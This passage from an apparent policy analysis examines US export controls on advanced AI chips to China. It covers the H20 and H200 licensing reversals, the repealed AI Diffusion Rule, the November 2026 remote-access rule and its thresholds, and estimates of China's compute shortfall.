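| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. It required a licence for memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package, which covered every type then in production. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory, and Huawei needs it for its Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS also added controls on 24 types of chip-making equipment and put 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese, on its list of restricted buyers. The memory rule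 exempted memory already mounted beside a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling China the H20 even though Huawei could not legally buy the same memory for its own chips.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence for about another four months. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or the two combined.

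Nvidia had large stocks of the H20, a chip designed for China. It first warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, then recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended in April 2025. In that quarter it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the letter arrived, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Adding the charge to the lost sales would overstate the damage, because Nvidia would have had to pay for making the chips out of that revenue. Its total sales in the April quarter were still about $44 billion.

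The ban lasted three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced the government had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Critics asked how a payment could make a security risk acceptable. By the end of the month the government still had not put the arrangement into a regulation.

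The money hardly mattered, because the Chinese government had begun to discourage purchases. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials urged companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia denied that the flaws existed. It reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter of the ban.

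### The H200: allowed by Washington, held up by Beijing

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25% share. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 combines the H100's processor with faster memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's.

BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. It now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the main conditions. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the quantity it ships to American customers for use in the United States, and these shipments may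 not take production capacity away from those customers. Chinese buyers must have procedures for screening whom they deal with.

An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, so processors made in Taiwan enter the country and incur a 25% import tariff. This route has a legal advantage because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

American officials seem to have wanted the H200 sales to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve them faster. The government eventually cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Yet in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026,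 *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. According to press reports that month, officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American allowance was up to 100,000 chips and that most of it had to stay outside the mainland.

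H200 chips then began to accumulate in Hong Kong. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 were waiting there. One person said several large Chinese internet companies had by then received about 10,000 each. Small numbers had also arrived through intermediaries.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20 and H200, in the quarter that ended in October 2026. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each. On the unofficial market in mainland China, a server with eight H200s costs about $900,000, or more than $110,000 per chip. Even allowing for a large mark-up and the rest of the server, $4,000 is implausibly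 low. Most of the stockpile must have been sold in some other way or recorded elsewhere, or it is smaller than the two people think. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of it also arrived within about four months.

On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. A day earlier the administration had moved against Chinese companies renting American chips abroad, but the policy on direct sales did not change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he did not expect it to, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

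Huang, the most prominent advocate of selling to China, had resigned on 12 November over reports about his private life. He returned as chief executive on 23 November with Trump's support, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). He did not regain his influence in Congress. Some of the reports concerned a former executive of a company suspected of diverting chips to China, and lawmakers who had long wanted tighter controls gained support.

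The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that in early December the responsible committees agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking, and the Match Act would press allied countries to stop servicing chip-making tools in China. None of the three was law in the first days of December. The United States still permitted H200 sales to China in principle, but Nvidia was selling none there, and China was admitting few of the chips already at its border.

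### How far behind China is in compute

Shipment figures alone are not enough to judge the controls, because China also makes chips, rents them abroad and obtains some illegally. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors at the end of 2025 and China would have 4.6 million. That would give the United States about three quarters of the two countries' total.

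China's 4.6 million chips consisted of about 2.7 million that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei. On this projection, most of China's stock was still American-designed after three years of controls.

The projection is too rough to support a precise ratio. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which makes China look weaker than it is. It also assumes that China would receive 1.9 million H20s and planned B20s in 2024 and 2025, but the H20 ban interrupted these deliveries. Finally, it counts weak and strong processors equally. If all 1.9 million had been H20s, their total processing performance would have equalled that of only about 284,000 H100s. The gap in computing power is therefore probably wider than three to one.

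Harithas doubts that national totals are the right measure, because a country trains a frontier model with the chips it can gather for one developer. The largest American training cluster he cites had about 100,000 processors, and he thinks China could already match it and perhaps keep pace up to several hundred thousand. He expects the controls to matter more by 2030, when he thinks a single model may need millions of chips and China could no longer rely on a mixture of smuggled, weakened and home-made ones. If he is right, the Chinese models that rival American ones today are not evidence that the controls have failed, but they also give little reason to think the controls will work later. His forecast depends on training runs continuing to grow and on Chinese factories staying behind.

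Estimates of how much those factories produce differ widely. CSIS projects 1.9 million Huawei Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs for 2024 and 2025 together, while Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Some of the difference may come from what each figure counts, since the CSIS figure covers two years and Huawei had a stock of processor parts that TSMC had made for an intermediary before stopping the supply in late 2024. But the gap is so large that this may not explain all of it. Harithas expects China to conceal both its capacity and its yields (the share of chips that work), which is a reason to be wary of any single figure, including his.

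Sources agree more on why production is difficult. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. It uses older machines that need several exposures to print one fine pattern. An opinion essay published by the Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of the yield. The essay adds that Chinese chipmakers cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, or enough of the packaging that joins memory to the processor.

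### Signs of shortage

Chinese buyers' behaviour is stronger evidence than the production estimates. By the end of October 2026, the unofficial price of an H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, even though the chip was two generations behind Nvidia's newest. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card weak enough to export, at about $11,400 each. In 2025 Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card because they hoped Washington would soon let them buy something better.

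Nvidia has told its partners they may receive only 5 to 10% of what they ordered. Total orders from China exceed 6 million cards, and Nvidia can make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Buyers want the cards mainly for inference, so they lack capacity to serve customers as much as they lack capacity to train models.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, released in late 2025, says the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek trained it with less compute. The Asia Society essay says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, limited daily new subscriptions to its coding service to 20% of their earlier number after demand overwhelmed its servers, and that DeepSeek's service often slows down.

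These last two examples prove less than the essay suggests. American developers also restrict use when demand outgrows their data centres, which can happen to a well-supplied company with a successful product. Chinese import policy is also responsible for part of the 2026 shortage if hundreds of thousands of H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong. The evidence supports the claim that Chinese developers have much less compute than they would buy in an open market, but it is harder to say how much of the shortfall each government has caused.

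### Whether a lack of chips slows research

Better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage might also slow this progress.

Barnett (2025) tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, DeepSeek's V3 and Llama 3 from the American company Meta, had used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. For each innovation, he used the original research paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the power of the hardware. He then checked how many of the experiments would have fitted under various limits.

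About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible on no more than eight H100s. A similar share would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used one machine with eight chips much weaker than the H100. Nine of the innovations were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so a short run using almost no total compute was enough to check them, though testing some of them properly took a lot of hardware at once.

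Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. This seems right for the kind of innovation he studied. China has millions of AI chips, and many of its companies and universities could run an experiment that needs eight or even a thousand. Chinese developers can also read what foreign researchers publish.

His method underestimates how much computing power research takes, as he acknowledges. He counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in a large model. He also excluded the secret methods of companies that work at the largest scale, such as OpenAI, and all improvements made after pre-training. But researchers with fewer chips would probably learn to run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

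Among the innovations that needed appreciable compute, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about two and a half each year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around a thousand H100s and 10²⁴ operations. A large Chinese company would still have enough chips, but its researchers would have to compete for them with colleagues serving customers.

Better algorithms do not cancel an advantage in chips, even if Chinese researchers invent them as quickly as American researchers do. A method that halves the compute needed for training helps everyone who knows it, and a developer with three times as much compute can still train at three times the scale. But each improvement also lets China reach a given level of dangerous capability with fewer chips. Export controls are therefore better suited to keeping China behind than to preventing it from gaining any particular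 capability.

### Dependence or supply

The case for selling chips to China is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Huang repeated this argument to Congress on 1 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He said a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry and cause the United States to lose its influence over AI. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei will have fewer customers to fund its next generation of chips. A ban would give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its products before selling them abroad. Huang has a financial interest in this argument, since he values China's AI market at $50 billion, but his motives do not determine whether it is correct.

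Opponents of selling advanced chips to China argue that the country lacks compute and that the sales would supply it. Amodei has continued to argue that withholding the chips is the right strategy. The Asia Society essay argues that selling Nvidia's chips gives Chinese developers products that China could not make, and frees Huawei's scarce processors for export. It also rejects the common defence that the H20 and H200 are out of date, because a Chinese company serving customers around the world needs many decent chips more than a few of the best.

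Both arguments can be true over different periods, and much depends on whether Huawei has trouble selling its chips or making them. Chinese companies have ordered twice as many RTX PRO 5500s as Nvidia can make and pay several times last year's price for H200s, so Huawei can presumably sell nearly everything it produces. An imported H200 then adds to China's supply and takes little business from Huawei. If Huawei had unsold chips, each H200 might instead replace an Ascend, and China's total compute would barely rise. The amounts are also large, since 600,000 H200s would provide about twice as much computing power, by TPP, as 1.9 million H20s.

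Supporters of sales could reply that software matters more than this year's revenue. Engineers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to make their models run on Ascend processors, and each move makes the next one easier. This is probably the best part of the argument, because software habits outlast any generation of chips, but it is difficult to test. Huang says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips has fallen from nearly all of it to effectively nothing. That could reflect what companies are allowed to buy more than what they prefer. The same companies have ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards, which suggests that they still prefer Nvidia.

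China's reluctance since 2025 to let in the H20 and the H200 freely suggests that its leaders, like Huang, take dependence on American chips seriously. But they have also shown that they can limit it. By admitting some H200s for training and reserving inference for Chinese processors, they can use American chips where domestic ones are weakest and still guarantee Huawei its customers. Washington therefore cannot make China dependent on American chips without Beijing's cooperation.

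China wanted its own chips before the American controls, and its government had been spending heavily on the industry since 2014. The controls gave private companies such as Alibaba a much stronger reason to help, since after 2022 they could no longer count on buying from Nvidia. Repealing the controls would not fully remove that reason, because a company that has seen the US government ban a chip and allow it again within three months will want another supplier whatever the current policy is.

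China's dependence on American chips is also of little use to the United States unless it is willing to cut off the supply. Threatening to do so could be valuable for deterrence, since stopping chip deliveries is much less dangerous than sabotaging a data centre. But a cutoff would take effect slowly, because chips already delivered keep working for years. The H20 ban was the closest the United States came to trying one, and the government dropped it after three months, during a trade dispute in which China was restricting exports of minerals that American industry needed.

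The United States can sell chips to China and still hold back the Chinese chip industry by refusing to sell it the tools for making them. The Trump administration has done roughly this. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told the Senate in June 2026 that controls on chip-making equipment were crucial to the American lead. The policy is more coherent than Lutnick made it sound in his remark about addiction. If the tool controls hold, China cannot easily replace the chips it buys, so the threat to stop selling remains effective. However, the same controls remove much of the reason to sell. If Huawei cannot get the machines it needs to expand, it cannot make full use of a protected market, and American companies have less need to compete with it for customers.

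The dependence argument would be stronger if Chinese factories could meet domestic demand, because each Nvidia sale would then take a sale from Huawei. But in that case the Chinese government would have even less reason to let Nvidia's chips in.

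## Chips in third countries: the AI Diffusion Rule and the remote-access rule

Chinese customers can get around controls on direct sales to China by using chips that American companies sell to other countries. For example, a buyer in Malaysia can lawfully import a processor and then ship it on to China. The buyer can also keep the processor in Malaysia and let a Chinese customer use it over the internet, which for several years looked legal.

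The US AI Diffusion Rule, issued under President Biden in January 2025, would have limited how many chips most countries could receive. The Trump administration dropped it and in November 2026 issued a remote-access rule that depends mainly on who uses the chips.

### Quotas for most of the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), five days before Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted the countries and companies that BIS trusted. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, officials wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions.

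The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying chips almost freely. Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could buy almost none. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), fell in between.

Each country in the middle group had a quota of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is

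790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900.

A government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with the United States. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and a customer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. According to JD Supra, the customer still had to sign a certification, and BIS wanted notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s).

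Operators of large data centres were supposed to use a different route, for which Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes two kinds of approval. A company from the United States or a favoured ally could apply for "universal" approval, a single authorisation to build around the world. Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" approval, which covered one country at a time and came with its own allocation, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

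An operator with universal approval had to keep at least three quarters of its AI compute in the United States and the favoured countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. An American operator also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's whole quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* confirms that chips sent to approved operators would not have counted against the quota. The quotas were therefore much less strict than they looked, and mainly limited companies that could not or would not meet American security standards.

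The 7% limit also suggests that China was not the only concern. Nonproliferation and denial do not fully explain the quotas for Poland and India, which are neither terrorist groups nor rivals of the United States. BIS set those quotas partly because chips sold there might have moved on to China, but it also seems to have wanted the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and a few allied countries, where no other government could seize them or bargain with them.

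### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule also contained the first American export control specifically on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad on American chips. Companies from the United States and the favoured countries could still have stored their weights in those countries without a licence if they protected them well enough.

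BIS exempted open-weight models, since a licence cannot stop the spread of a file that anyone can download. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because guarding them would achieve little. These exemptions were sensible, but they meant the control would cover fewer models each time someone released a better open one. A licence requirement also does not by itself prevent theft. The storage conditions might have helped prevent it and were arguably the more useful half of the control.

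### Objections and retreat

Nvidia criticized the Diffusion Rule as soon as it appeared, calling it overreach that would weaken American technological leadership. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the quotas would encourage countries in the middle group to look elsewhere for AI infrastructure, by which he chiefly meant China. Anthropic supported the rule but asked BIS to lower the licence-free allowance of 1,700 chips, because smugglers could place many orders that each stayed under the limit.

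Smith's warning was weaker in the short run than it sounded, because Huawei could not make enough processors for China in 2025, let alone for India, Brazil and the Gulf. But governments plan data centres over decades, and some might have accepted worse chips later to avoid depending on a supplier that limited how many they could buy.

Partner governments objected to being placed in a lower group as much as to the limits themselves. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, and two European commissioners publicly complained that the rule restricted the others. Within the EU's single market, a company in Warsaw could have faced a quota that its competitor in Berlin did not. Poland, a NATO ally that buys much of its military equipment from the United States, was in the same group as countries with no US alliance.

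Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to start complying. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the decision in the context of protests from industry and American allies. BIS said that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. That week Trump was touring the Gulf, where the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation.

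No exporter ever had to comply with the quotas, so nobody knows whether they would have slowed China's access to chips or driven customers to Huawei.

### Renting instead of buying

The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime BIS went back to enforcing its older licence requirements, which covered about 40 countries but not Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as controls on China tightened, these four had become some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but Chinese companies could also rent chips that stayed in those countries.

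The Wall Street Journal described one such case in June 2025. Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, and their company rented about 300 servers there to train a model. If each server held the usual eight chips, the company could use about 2,400 advanced processors without importing any.

Since October 2023, BIS had required a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy H100s without one. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, ending an uncertainty left by the retreat from the Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But if a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to the same subsidiary, it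 was less clear whether the export was "for" the subsidiary and so needed a licence. Cloud companies had relied for years on older BIS advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing capacity is not subject to export controls because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

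The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on 12 November 2026 that a rule against remote access was nearly ready. Huang resigned from Nvidia the same day. The scandal over Megaspeed, a customer suspected of diverting chips, may have sped up the rule, but officials had evidently been working on it for some time. BIS released the rule a few days later and said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

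The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

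An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites connected physically or digitally to pool their computing work. BIS also counts indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a data centre may need a licence because it serves a company outside the listed countries that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. This prevents a Chinese developer from using a local start-up to get around the rule, but it could also affect a European AI company that merely has a large Chinese customer.

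The chip seller is responsible for finding all this out and can no longer protect itself by not asking. It has to obtain the data centre's records of customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

Obligations continue after delivery. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve Thai banks and a year later leases 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Thailand even though no chip has moved, so the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone who possesses the chips, including American companies' foreign data centres and operators who took no part in importing the hardware. Operators who were already over the threshold have until 17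 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence, or they may face limits on future supplies.

BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 rule, and now holds that chips were always "for" a Chinese company if that company used more than half of a data centre's compute. This test and the new threshold of 12 million TPP cover different cases. A Chinese company renting all 300 H100s in a small data centre is well under the threshold but uses more than half of the compute. One renting 1,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a large data centre uses only 5% of the compute but exceeds the threshold.

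### The exemption for recommender systems

The new licence requirement does not apply to compute that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which video or product to show a user next. The supplier must file a report, and the system may rank or filter existing content but not generate new content. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also spares Chinese social media and shopping companies with millions of foreign customers, and the data centres in South-East Asia that serve them.

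The same chip can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. BIS relies on the word "exclusively" and on the report, but neither shows how the chips are used. The monitoring software that Ansari describes might show this, but nobody has systematically tested it on uncooperative customers. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists the details of this exemption among the questions BIS has not answered.

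### How much compute 12 million TPP is

BIS did not translate its threshold into hardware, but National Law Review did:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is small by the standards of frontier training. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Assume that 758 H100s do 16-bit arithmetic without the sparsity shortcut, that they never break down, and that they achieve 40% of their peak speed because they spend the rest of the time waiting for data. Together they perform

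758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second,

so the training run takes

(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 67 million seconds,

or a little over two years. A model at the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten. No company would attempt either, since the result would be out of date long before it was finished.

But GPT-4 is an old model, and developers have since learned to do more with less. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of work by H800s, whose arithmetic speed is the same as the H100's. At that rate, 758 of them would need

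2,800,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,700 hours,

or about five months. V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. A Chinese company can therefore stay under the threshold and still train a capable model, though not one that competes with the best. If training methods keep improving, the same 12 million TPP will buy a better model every year.

The November rule lets Chinese companies use up to 12 million TPP of compute at any one time, for as many years as they like. The Diffusion Rule's allowance of 26.9 million TPP applied to a customer's purchases in one year, and companies with headquarters in China could not use it. Although the two numbers measure different things, WilmerHale compares them, calling the November threshold notably low and observing that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

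A low threshold is also harder to enforce. Including its share of server and cooling power, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 758 of them need about one megawatt. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A one-megawatt cluster fits easily inside a much larger building, where neither satellite images nor electricity use would reveal it. BIS will learn of it mostly from the operator's records.

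BIS appears to count access at each data centre or linked group of data centres, rather than a Chinese company's worldwide total. If so, a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, provided it did not use more than half of any one data centre. It could hardly combine them for a single training run, because distant machines exchange data slowly and joining the data centres might cause BIS to count them together. But separate clusters are good enough for answering customers' questions and for much research, since about half of the innovations Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100s.

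### South-East Asia and Brazil

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries pose an unusually high risk of diversion, and the commerce secretary can add others. Exports to about 45 countries now need such licences. For all other countries, the rule lifts the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS has now formally repealed along with the country groups and the control on model weights.

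Companies with an American headquarters or parent do not need a licence to receive chips in these five countries, as long as the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor has to apply for a licence. The Diffusion Rule also preferred trusted operators, but it favoured companies from close allies too, which this exemption does not. The exemption makes some sense as a precaution, because American authorities can punish an American company more easily. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over the local firms that host governments want to support, which will make it harder to persuade those governments that the rule's purpose is security.

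BIS has threatened governments as well as companies. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under American export rules. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), it will also consider how well a country's own export controls work when deciding on individual licences.

Malaysia had begun to respond the week before the rule came out, when its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American officials need this kind of information and cannot easily gather it themselves in a foreign country. It would be more useful for detecting missing chips than for identifying forbidden customers, because electricity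 bills do not show who is renting the chips.

### The United Arab Emirates

Lawyers disagree about what the November rule did to the UAE. Holland & Knight describes a new licence requirement for chips going there, while Legal 500 says the rule preserved the favourable treatment that BIS had granted in July 2026. Legal 500's account fits the record better, because BIS's summary of the November rule names only the five countries above and the UAE already needed licences. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) shows that the July rule moved the country into a more trusted group but expressly kept the licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for approved buyers. Holland & Knight probably calls the requirement new because BIS restated it when it removed the Diffusion Rule.

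The approved buyers are UAE government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and two Emirati companies, the AI group G42 and its cloud business Core42. The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, until 6 April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for a decision on their own record. Other buyers in the UAE need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) links these terms to the AI framework of May 2025, under which the UAE promised to match its purchases with investment in American data centres.

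The UAE thus got through negotiation much of what the Diffusion Rule would have offered in return for meeting published standards. Negotiation lets the United States ask for things, such as investment, that it could not require in a general rule. But the UAE's terms don't show other countries what they would have to do to get the same. Singapore is also a close American security partner, but its local companies face case-by-case review.

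The exemption for approved buyers does not cover their customers. The data-centre control applies everywhere abroad, including the UAE, so G42 would need a licence to let Chinese companies use more than 12 million TPP.

### Chips that Chinese companies design

Chinese companies could also get compute from abroad by designing a chip and having a foreign factory make it. BIS had already told factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI processor unless someone shows otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer is from China or another country that needs licences. Factories must also get a licence before shipping certain AI chips for any designer that BIS has not approved or authorised.

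TSMC's experience explains the concern. It made processor parts for an intermediary, and the parts ended up with Huawei. The new terms also burden companies that had no part in such diversion. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

### Doubts about BIS's authority

American export law gives BIS power over goods, software and technology that cross borders. Renting out a computer does not obviously send any of these across a border. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over cloud access, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the bill. Congress has not passed it.

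BIS's legal position is strongest where a seller ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese customers, because the shipment is an export and BIS has long restricted exports based on their end use. Its position looks weaker against an operator that received its chips lawfully years ago and now changes tenants. A court would have to accept that a chip can be "transferred" even though its location and owner stay the same.

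BIS's claim that a Chinese company's majority use of a data centre has needed a licence since 2023 is even more contentious, because it would mean that some operators broke the law while following BIS's published advice. BIS says these operators should report themselves, so they have to either disclose something they believed was legal or hope that BIS doesn't investigate. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

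Nvidia had apparently anticipated the 50% test. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, it told data-centre operators earlier in November that at least 51% of their business had to come from customers outside China. That would not be enough under the new control, because an operator with 10,000 H100s that rented 49% of them to Chinese companies would be providing more than six times the permitted compute.

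### Access inside the United States, and licences

A Chinese company can still rent American chips in the United States. The November rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported, as National Law Review explains. A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Johor could in principle move its work to an American cloud company without a licence under this rule.

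Remote access looks like a large loophole if the aim is to deny China compute, because a Chinese developer ends up with as much compute as before. But it has some advantages for the United States. American courts and investigators can reach the data centre, and the operator can close the account within minutes, whereas a ban on chip sales leaves China with the chips it already has. Chinese companies presumably know this, which may be one reason many of them preferred Malaysia.

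The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to rented chips in allied countries. If Chinese developers are going to use some American chips anyway, the United States has more control over chips they rent abroad than over chips they own at home. American policy in late 2026 did not reflect this. BIS was willing to let each approved Chinese company buy up to 100,000 H200s, which is more than 130 times the compute at which renting now requires a licence.

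How much the November rule restricts China therefore depends on which licences BIS grants. Case-by-case review could mean routine approval for well-known Chinese internet companies or near-total refusal, and BIS has not published the criteria. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, about a month before existing data centres need their licences.

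## Chip smuggling and location checks

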